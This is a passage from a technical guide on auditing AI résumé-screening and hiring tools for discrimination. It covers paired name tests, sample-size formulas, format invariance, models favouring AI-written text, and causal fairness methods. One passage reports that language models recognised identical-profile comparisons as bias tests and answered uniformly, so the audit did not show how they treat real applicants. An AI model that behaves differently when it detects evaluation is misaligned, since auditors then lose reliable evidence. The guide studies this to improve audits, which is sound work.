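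Ethnicity was almost impossible to recover, with AUCs between 0.499 and 0.540 for the same three models. Earlier, *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) had found that résumés GPT wrote for people with Asian and Hispanic names did suggest that the applicant was an immigrant. The German questionnaires already specified languages, education and skills, which perhaps left the models less to invent. Leininger and colleagues also told the models that every applicant was 40. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced when it could invent whole careers. It then gave those résumés lower scores, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*.

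An applicant who asks a language model for help can avoid some of this by leaving their name out of the prompt.

### A model may ignore what it could infer

High recoverability means that someone could build a discriminatory rule from the remaining details, not that the employer's tool uses one. Tan and colleagues' prompt told the models to guess from stereotypes and gave an example, whereas a model scoring a résumé isn't instructed to consider ethnicity.

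Their results also show that how well a model can identify a group is only loosely related to how it treats applicants from that group. Gemini 3 Flash could identify gender and ethnicity about equally well, yet across the models the ranking followed ethnicity far more than gender. In the Sydney experiment, Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on hiring scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100, although the models could identify the group perfectly when the cues were explicit. Most of the models shortlisted everybody, so a test with stronger competition for places might have found an effect.

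A hiring tool can discriminate even when the remaining details barely reveal the group. Suppose 2% of female applicants attended a women's college and nothing else on the résumés is related to sex. The AUC for predicting sex is only 0.51, but a tool could still reject every one of those women because of the college. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to look at the tool's decisions, for example by swapping names or other markers, or examine what the model represents internally.

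Anonymising résumés is therefore a useful but limited precaution for employers. Removing names takes almost no effort and lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.78 in the American data. But Parasurama told Emory Goizueta Business School that an algorithm can't be made blind to gender, and that employers should monitor outcomes instead. Deleting languages, volunteering and hobbies would hide more, but would also remove information that some jobs need. An employer that deletes these details should do so for every applicant, because the models in Singapore tended to rank a résumé with the extra section above the same résumé without it.

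## Change one marker and compare the decisions

A paired test is the most direct way to find out whether a tool reacts to a marker. The auditor makes two versions of an application that differ only in the marker, submits both and compares the decisions. If a tool repeatedly advances Emily Walsh and rejects Lakisha Washington with the same résumé, the name is the cause. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's workings, and researchers used the test on human recruiters long before they used it on software. It is of little use for assessment games, because the auditor has no text to edit.

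### Building the pairs

The marker should signal the group and as little else as possible. Researchers usually use names. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but thought this might convey more than race.

The auditor then has to check that people read the marker as intended. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common in one racial group, and asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people didn't recognise as such. Using several names per group also helps, in case one is unusual. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, uses five names per group and recalculates the results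 with each name left out in turn.

Holding qualifications fixed is easy with software, which can receive the same résumé twice in separate sessions. A human recruiter would notice the duplicate, so researchers send recruiters different résumés and assign the names at random. Differences in résumé quality then average out over many applications, but may not in a small batch. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports this problem in a test of five current language models. In one subset of the data, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the models' scores against Black names by 0.32 points. The Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

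If the tool ranks candidates side by side, the auditor also has to randomise their order. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, listing a candidate first improved their rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Models can also recognise side-by-side comparisons as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. These ties don't show how the models would treat real applicants, who never have identical résumés. The researchers therefore spread the names over profiles of varying quality, and the models then volunteered fairness or bias testing as the purpose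 only 2% of the time.

### Counting the pairs that split

In most pairs, both versions get the same decision. These pairs show how selective the tool is, but not which name it prefers, so the significance test ignores them. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version advances, and c the number in which only the Black-named version does. If the tool favours neither group, each split pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how far the counts are from an even split:

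χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the white-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443:

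χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Someone who tossed 1,396 coins would usually get between 661 and 735 heads, so 953 is far outside the range expected by chance. The size of the gap, calculated over all the pairs, is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. An auditor should report both the comparison with chance and the size of the gap, because with enough pairs even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

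An exact calculation of the coin-toss probability is better when there are fewer than about 25 split pairs. With 11 split pairs, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 in 6.5% of cases.

GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or about one in nine, but these favoured each race almost equally often (1,382 to 1,421). Individual names may have changed many of its decisions without favouring either race, or the model may have answered inconsistently, which can happen even with its randomness set to zero. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by submitting each application twice without changes and counting how often the decisions differ.

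### How human employers respond

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and each pair had one Black-sounding name and one white-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. This 3.2-point gap was about as large as the increase from eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names.

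Most of the employers showed no preference, usually because they called nobody back. Of the rest, 111 favoured the white names and 46 favoured the Black names. The average gap could reflect a slight bias in every employer or a strong bias in a few, and these figures are equally consistent with both.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a larger experiment partly to find out which. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 companies, up to four pairs per job. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Adjusted for other details of the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the earlier study. They suggest that very large employers may be less biased. The overall contact rate was also much higher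 than in the earlier study.

The gap varied a lot between companies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected at most about one of them to be a false alarm. Men and women had the same contact rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others women. An auditor should therefore break down the results of a paired test by type of job, as with selection rates.

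### Fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues adapted this design to language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of applicants for each. The prompt told the model to act as an HR manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. The table shows results for seven of the 14 models. A positive number means the model favoured white names or men.

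| Model | Release | Share advanced in race test | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
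| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 later models also tested for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, and suggest that developers' tuning against bias overshot and then improved. The evidence that later models don't favour white names is good. But the claim about the earlier generation rests on one model, and the researchers didn't test whether tuning caused the change. They also compare GPT-3.5's gap with a human gap of 1.6 points, which they attribute to Kline and colleagues. The headline figure in that study is 2.1, so the model's bias was about the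 same size as the large employers'.

These gaps are too small for an impact ratio to flag. GPT-3.5 advanced about 92% of applicants with white names and 90% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.98. A tool that fails a paired test can easily pass the four-fifths rule. The paired test detects such small effects because the two applicants are identical in every other respect.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including newer and larger ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. None of their 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. They used only 12 base profiles in each area, so the result may not hold for very different applications. Current models probably react little to a name by itself, and when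 they do react, they tend to favour Black applicants and women.

Both studies switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, but an employer might well leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the slight advantage for Black names in ratings shrank further. But in the Singapore study, asking the models for reasons widened the gap between groups about as often as it narrowed it, so an auditor should use the employer's setting.

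### The preference for white names reported in 2024

Results from a few years ago looked very different. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert text into a long list of numbers. A program can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. They put different names on real résumés and looked at the top 10% for each job. White names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Among men, white names were ahead in all 27 tests.

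The 85.1% is the share of tests with a significant preference for white names, and doesn't show how large the preference was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the data to measure its size. For one of the models, the average impact ratio between Black and white men was 0.763 when the top 50 candidates advance. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55% of cases.

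Those figures probably overstate the bias. The researchers always divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group was ahead, so chance differences would push the ratio below 1 even without bias. Drawing 50 names at random from a large, evenly mixed pool would give an average ratio of about 0.81, and a ratio below 0.8 almost half the time. Chance may matter less in the real rankings, where versions of the same résumé tend to land close together. Still, the 2024 analysis is better evidence of a preference for white names, because it recorded which group was ahead.

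The direction of that preference depended on the choice of names. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, which reflects the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common name may be a single token while a rare one is several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) warns that matching names on demographics alone doesn't make a model's inputs comparable.

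Typical names are useful for measuring how typical applicants are treated, whatever the reason, while equally rare names come closer to isolating the effect of race. An auditor with the resources to do so should test both sets and report the results separately.

The studies also gave the models different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models ranked résumés by similarity, while Gao and colleagues' chat models answered yes or no. The passage of time can't fully explain the different results, because Gao and colleagues found no preference for white names in models released in 2024 either. Embedding models learn to match texts and may get less tuning against bias than chat models. The reassuring results for chat models therefore may not apply to an employer's résumé search that uses an embedding model.

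### What a name test misses

An employer can pass a name test by deleting names, but its tool may still treat groups very differently. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general language models on about 10,000 real applications with names and contact details removed. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was between 0.640 and 0.809, depending on the model, and only one model stayed above 0.8. The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own product scored 0.957 in the same comparison. A name test could not have detected these gaps, though they don't prove bias because the researchers didn't hold qualifications fixed.

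A model can also ignore names but react to a less obvious marker. In Singapore, some models responded to a languages line on otherwise identical résumés. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. The title of another paper, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), summarises the problem. Developers presumably know the famous name experiments and may have tuned their models to pass them, so a good result on names is weak evidence about other markers.

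When a name changes a decision, race may not be the only reason, because names also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers whose children had that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex. Language models may be more sensitive to particular names. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), a test of models that recommend doctors, reports that individual names had effects beyond the gender and ethnicity they signalled.

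Names also suggest age. Both human experiments used names that were distinctive among people born between 1974 and 1979, who are now about 50. If an auditor pairs one of these names with one that became popular in the 1990s, the test will mix the effects of race and age.

Changing a marker by itself can also make an application implausible. If a résumé mentions a degree from Wellesley, a women's college, and the auditor replaces Emily with Greg, the contradiction may cause a low score. The auditor can change the college too, but must then find one of equal standing, and the test will measure the combined effect of both changes. It is often best to start by changing a plausible bundle of markers together. If the bundle changes decisions, the auditor can vary its parts separately, leaving out combinations that make no sense.

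Some employers have a language model summarise résumés for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) finds the effect of names in such systems mainly in the evaluative wording of the summaries, and warns that average gaps can miss it. An auditor therefore needs to compare the summaries as well as the final recommendations.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the effects of race and gender varied with the prompt template. Gaps can also appear when a realistic prompt replaces a bare test prompt, so the auditor should use the employer's actual prompt, including the company description and any instructions about whom to select.

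### Choosing the number of pairs

The number of pairs depends on how often pairs split and how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a gap at the usual 5% significance level, a good approximation is

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

where d is the share of pairs that split and g is the gap, both as fractions. With GPT-3.5's split rate of 5.8%, a gap of 2 points requires about 1,140 pairs and a gap of 1 point about 4,600. If pairs split twice as often, the auditor needs twice as many. A few hundred pairs are enough for a small pilot to estimate d.

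Pairs from the same job posting are not fully independent. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment on employers, uses the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

DE = 1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Here, k is the number of applications per vacancy, and ICC is the correlation between their outcomes. With four applications per vacancy and a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs 2.5 times as many applications. After this adjustment, the experiment required 10,612 applications, and the researchers sent 36,880.

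Pairing removes much of this problem, because a strict employer is strict with both versions. For GPT-3.5, Gao and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, which allows for the four pairs per posting, runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Ignoring the postings gives almost the same interval. An auditor can't assume the two intervals will match, but can easily correct for shared postings by averaging the differences within each posting and treating each average as one observation. Adding postings and résumés is also better than running hundreds of names through the same few.

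Testing many models, groups or markers produces false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction works here as it does for positions. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so Gao and colleagues' limit for 14 models was 0.36%. Two of the nine models that favoured Black names, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant at that limit. The auditor should name the most important comparison before collecting data, so that the results can't influence the choice.

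If a test finds no gap, the auditor should state how large a gap it could have missed. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of published results on fairness in hiring tools, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Planting a known bias in the data is a useful way to check whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran shifted some rankings by 0.50 places and measured 0.48, but they couldn't reliably detect a shift of 0.10.

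As with impact ratios, the test should use the employer's cutoff. When given no cutoff, the models Gao and colleagues tested advanced between 13% and 91% of applicants in the race test, but an employer may interview only 5%. If the tool gives scores, the auditor can record both scores in each pair and apply the employer's cutoff afterwards.

The auditor should record the exact model version and date, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited four language models that decided whether to invest in startups, and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. An employer that rents a model could also find itself relying on an audit of a model it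 no longer uses. It is therefore worth keeping a fixed set of pairs to rerun regularly.

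## Test properties that should not matter at all

A résumé has many properties with no obvious link to any demographic group, such as its file format, its layout and whether a language model polished the wording. In most jobs these properties are also unrelated to ability, though a graphic designer's layout is an exception. If such a property changes decisions, some applicants are rejected for no good reason, and this may happen to one group more often than another.

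### How an invariance test works

An invariance test holds the evidence of competence fixed, changes how the application presents it, and counts the decisions that change. It works like a paired test, except that the change isn't meant to signal the applicant's group. For example, the auditor might submit the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text, or turn its bullet points into paragraphs. Layout can affect the decision because a program that reads a two-column page straight across may put a job title in the middle of a list of skills.

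A rewrite can accidentally change the evidence. If it turns "helped with payroll" into "managed payroll", the candidate claims more, and a higher score would be reasonable. The auditor has to check every version against the original facts before scoring it. As in a paired test, resubmitting the same application unchanged gives a baseline. If 3% of decisions change between identical submissions and 10% change between formats, the format accounts for only about 7 percentage points.

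### Six small models and five versions of each résumé

Chen and Xiao (2026) ran a test of this kind on invented candidates in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, and listed the skills, knowledge and tasks each requires. For each occupation they created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates, 102 in all.

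Each candidate had five versions of a résumé. One used ordinary bullet points. The other four each added redundant wording, turned the bullets into paragraphs, imitated the polished style of AI writing, or imitated the garbled text and shuffled lines that can result when software extracts text from a file. A program then rejected any version that had lost a required fact or gained a skill, which left 505 of the 510 résumés.

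Six open language models scored each résumé separately against the job requirements. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of two candidates at a time. Validity is the share of pairs in which the candidate they had designed to be stronger scored higher. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose result changed when both résumés switched from the ordinary version to one of the others.

| System | Validity | Flip rate |
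|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25, a keyword-search formula | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Even the best model changed its choice in almost three out of ten comparisons. Keyword search was much more consistent, but mainly because the rewrites kept most of the phrases it matches. It was also poor at finding the stronger candidate, so its consistency was of little use.

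A flip is a sign of instability, but not necessarily an error. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly with bullet points and 80 with paragraphs, but 30 of its answers differ between the two formats. Ignoring ties, 15 answers must have changed from correct to wrong and 15 from wrong to correct. The model's accuracy is the same in both formats, but the winner depends on the format in 30 pairs.

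The flip rates also include changes milder than a reversal. Chen and Xiao's formula treats a tie as a separate result, so a pair that moves from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a flip. Ties are probably common, because language models tend to give round scores, so the share of pairs in which the winner and loser swap places must be lower than the table suggests. Chen and Xiao don't report how often a model's scores changed when it rescored an identical résumé, so some flips could be noise.

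The type of change mattered, at least for Qwen2.5, the only model with a reported breakdown. Imitated extraction errors flipped 47.2% of its decisions, AI polish 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and redundant wording 25.2%. But Qwen2.5 was not clearly better than keyword search at finding the stronger candidate, so the order may differ for other models.

All six models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024. An employer using a current commercial model could see far fewer flips. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer flips. When Chen and Xiao gave Gemma its instructions in the chat format it was trained on, the model's validity doubled from 28.7% to 57.6%, but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%.

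The flip rate also can't detect a bonus that a model gives to every polished résumé. Because both candidates' résumés are polished together, a model that added five points to each would keep every pair in the same order and have a flip rate of zero. In a real applicant pool, where only some people polish their résumés, those five points could decide who gets an interview. To find such an advantage, an auditor has to compare the model's scores for two versions of the same candidate's application.

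### Language models and the summaries they wrote

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) made that comparison in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They started with 2,245 real résumés that people had written before language models were widespread. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new summary from the rest. They then gave the same model both summaries, in random order, and had it pick the stronger one.

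The larger models nearly always picked their own summaries. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similar features, these models had a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82%. The bias is the difference between the probabilities of picking each summary, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would pick its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

A model's summary might be better than the human one, since it draws on the whole résumé, while some of the human summaries were only a few words long. Adjusting for length and tone doesn't fully rule this out. Two further checks make the result more convincing. In the first, 18 people judged 30 pairs each, and the three models checked this way tended to choose their own summary even when people preferred the human one. In the second, the researchers had the models polish the existing summary without changing the facts, which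 is how many applicants use them. The preference was generally weaker but didn't disappear.

Much of the bias against human writing, however, could be a bias toward the style that language models share, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right name. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with those of DeepSeek-V3, it chose DeepSeek's more often. DeepSeek favored its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but by only 12 and 15.5 points after adjustment. For an applicant, using any good model may matter more than guessing which one the employer uses.

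Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human-written and an AI-written version of five candidates' résumés, and the model chose four of the ten. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If 60% is a relative increase, AI-written versions took about 2.5 of the four places, compared with the 2 expected if authorship made no difference. Elsewhere in the paper, "more likely" refers to a difference in percentage points, and the imbalance would be larger if it means that here too.

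An employer can reduce the bias, but both remedies that Xu and colleagues tried have drawbacks. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek. Having two very small models vote alongside the main one lowered it to between 23% and 30% for all three.

The vote is less impressive than it looks, because random votes would also reduce the bias. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, the main model would be outvoted whenever both coins went against it. That would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, but make the choice of candidates more random. An employer that tries this remedy should check that the panel can still pick the better candidate.

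The models in this study belong to the GPT-4o generation, and several newer generations have replaced them, so the size of the preference may have changed. An employer can check this cheaply by repeating the test with its own model and a few hundred old résumés.

### Personality scores that changed with the file

Two older audits tested tools that claim to read an applicant's personality. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which used résumés and social media profiles. The researchers collected material from 94 participants and compared the scores each person got from different versions of it.

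Crystal often scored the same résumé differently when it was submitted as a PDF rather than as plain text. Humantic AI's scores could depend on whether the résumé contained a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI also connected résumés with other data about the applicant, often wrongly, and those connections persisted in later tests.

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) explains that a test has to be reliable to be valid, although a reliable test can still be invalid. If a person's score changes with the file format, at least one of the two scores must be wrong, so the audit didn't need to determine anyone's actual personality.

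The researchers measured reliability by the correlation between two sets of scores, with 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable level. Decisions can still change when scores meet these standards. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer passes the top half, about 14% of applicants would pass on one set of scores and fail on the other at a correlation of 0.90, and about 10% would at 0.95. The audit covered only scores, so it doesn't show whether anybody lost a job because of them.

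Humantic AI now sells "Buyer Intelligence", which tells salespeople about potential customers and still includes a personality profile, while Crystal's *For HR Professionals* still offers employers an assessment of how well a candidate's personality fits a role. The 2022 results can't show how the current software behaves, but an employer considering it could reasonably ask for the same comparison of file formats.

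### A bookshelf in the background

Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested video-interview software from the Munich company Retorio in 2021, according to the broadcaster's *AI Automation Lab Blackbox Reporting* (2023). The software scored people on the Big Five personality traits, which include conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated a white actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian man much more conscientious and less neurotic in front of a bookshelf than in front of a plain wall. Darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her score for agreeableness and raised her score for neuroticism. Changes to the sound had little effect.

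A headscarf can be a marker of religion as well as a matter of presentation, although here it moved the neuroticism score in a direction that most employers would welcome. The bookshelf is a cleaner test because it isn't part of the person. Inverse describes the darkened video's result as a hint of racial bias, but one woman's video can't show whether darkening would have hurt a white applicant's scores as much. The test used only a few people, so it shows that these details could change a score, but not how often they did.

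Retorio replied that an ordinary job interview takes such factors into account too. This reply is easier to understand given how the company trains its models. Retorio's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes models trained to predict the impression a person makes, using video clips of more than 12,000 people labeled with ratings from over 2,500 observers. If observers think people with books behind them are conscientious, a model that rewards bookshelves does what it was trained to do. But an employer wants to know whether the applicant will do the job well, and the observers had no information about that.

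Retorio now mainly sells AI coaching for sales teams. The product still analyses facial expressions and voice, and Retorio's undated FAQ says customers can also use it for hiring. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) reports that HireVue had stopped applying AI to interview video by 2022, after an outside audit. The paper also mentions a test by journalists in which taking the interview in another language changed the personality that a third product, myInterview, assigned to the applicant.

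### When instability becomes inequality

Any of these properties may affect one group more than another, depending on how much it changes decisions and how much its use differs between the groups.

Suppose 40% of group A and 10% of group B send their résumés in a certain format. The tool passes 60% of applicants who use any other format, but only 40% of those who use this one. If the groups are otherwise alike, their pass rates are

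group A: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 52%

group B: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 60% = 58%

The impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. If the format cuts the pass rate to 20% instead, the groups pass at 44% and 56%, and the ratio falls to 0.79. The gap in percentage points is a simple product:

gap = (difference in use) × (drop in pass rate)

Here that is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points in the milder case and 0.3 × 40 = 12 points in the other. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. The table shows two more cases.

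| Use in groups A and B | Pass rate without and with the format | Pass rates of A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 60% and 40% | 52% and 58% | 0.90 |
| 40% and 10% | 60% and 20% | 44% and 56% | 0.79 |
| 25% and 25% | 60% and 20% | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |
| 40% and 10% | 15% and 5% | 11% and 14% | 0.79 |

In the last row, a drop of 10 points produces the same ratio as a drop of 40 points in the second row. The ratio depends on the relative drop, and users of the format lose two-thirds of their chances in both rows. A selective employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule because of a penalty that looks small in percentage points.

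The second and third rows describe the same tool, and if the two groups are equally large, the same number of people fail because of the format in each row. The harm falls mostly on group A in the second row and equally on both groups in the third, so the format is a proxy under the working definition only in the second. An auditor can't tell which case applies by examining the model, because that depends on who applies and how they prepare their applications.

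Chen and Xiao's study and the one by Xu and colleagues measured only the effect on decisions, not whether women, older people or members of ethnic minorities use AI polish or particular layouts more or less than others. Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access to language models could widen existing inequalities, which is plausible. But people writing in their second language might use these tools more than native speakers do, in which case a preference for AI polish would favour them.

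An employer can supply part of the missing information from its own records by counting file formats and layouts by self-reported group and multiplying the difference between groups by the effect from its invariance test. Video backgrounds take more work, but someone in a shared room is presumably less likely to have a bookshelf behind them, so differences in income and housing could make backgrounds differ between groups too. Language model use is harder to identify, because a summary polished by a model looks much like one polished by a person.

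The calculation helps an auditor decide what to investigate first, but a property that affects all groups equally is still worth fixing. The employer in the third row rejects two-thirds of the applicants it would otherwise have passed if they use the wrong format. Converting every résumé to the same plain layout before scoring would probably remove most of the effect of format, though not that of polished wording.

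## Separate job-related causes from proxy causes

Paired and invariance tests change something that should not matter, so any consistent change in the decisions is a warning sign. Real applicants also differ in job-related qualifications. If a tool recommends 65% of men and 45% of women for a warehouse job, the men may be better qualified, the tool may be using a proxy, or both. The auditor has to find out how much of the gap comes from each cause, because an employer may have a good reason to keep rewarding a real qualification.

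### Compare applicants with equal qualifications

The simplest approach is to compare men and women who have the same qualifications. Suppose the warehouse job involves driving a forklift, and 80% of the male applicants but only 40% of the female applicants have a licence. The tool recommends 75% of applicants with a licence and 25% of those without, whatever their sex:

men: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%

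women: 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45%

The impact ratio is 0.69, but there is no gap between the groups among people with a licence or among people without one, so the licence explains the whole difference. When there are many qualifications, auditors usually run a regression, which estimates the gap between the groups while holding the other recorded features constant.

This comparison can go badly wrong if discrimination shaped the qualification. For example, the qualification could be the title of supervisor in a previous job instead of a licence. If men and women are equally able but their previous employers promoted men twice as often, all the numbers stay the same. The comparison again finds no gap among supervisors or among the rest, yet the tool is passing on the previous employers' preference. The male and female supervisors aren't equally able, because the women probably had to be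 better than the men to get the title. Economists call such a variable a bad control.

The comparison also fails if the job doesn't need the qualification. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance. The legal scholar Ian Ayres pointed out that a regression that controlled for the diploma would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the diploma rule was the practice in dispute. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias.

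Leaving out a relevant feature causes the opposite error, omitted-variable bias. An auditor with no record of forklift licences would see a 20-point gap and might blame the tool. Controlling for some features, such as postcodes, may hide a proxy, but leaving them out may hide a legitimate reason for a gap.

Jung and colleagues propose controlling instead for a single number, each person's outcome as predicted from all the available information. In hiring, this would be predicted job performance, so a diploma would count only as far as it predicts good work. They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones. The gap was substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for every recorded detail.

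The method is harder to use in hiring because employers have performance data only for the people they hired, and that data may consist only of managers' ratings.

An auditor could instead check whether the women a tool recommends perform better than the men it recommends. Such a gap might mean that the tool demands more of women, but it can also appear when the tool applies the same standard to both sexes, as Jung and colleagues show with an example about loans. Suppose strong male applicants have a 95% chance of doing well, strong female applicants have a 99% chance, and everyone else has a 50% chance. If a tool recommends everyone with at least a 90% chance, the women it recommends will do better than the men, even though the standard is the same.

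### Trace the paths from group to score

The causal method makes the auditor state which features count as qualifications and which count as proxies, and then measures the effect of each kind. It starts with a graph of what influences what. X is the protected attribute, B stands for job-related qualifications, R for proxies, and Y for the score. X can affect Y along three paths:

X → B → Y

X → R → Y

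X → Y

The graph also contains Z, background characteristics such as age that X doesn't cause but that may be related to everything else. The general framework comes from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), by Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies it to résumé screening and separates B from R.

Let x₀ be women, x₁ be men, and W be B and R together. E is the average over applicants, and W(x₀) is the qualifications and proxies applicants would have if they were women.

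total effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

direct effect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

indirect effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))]

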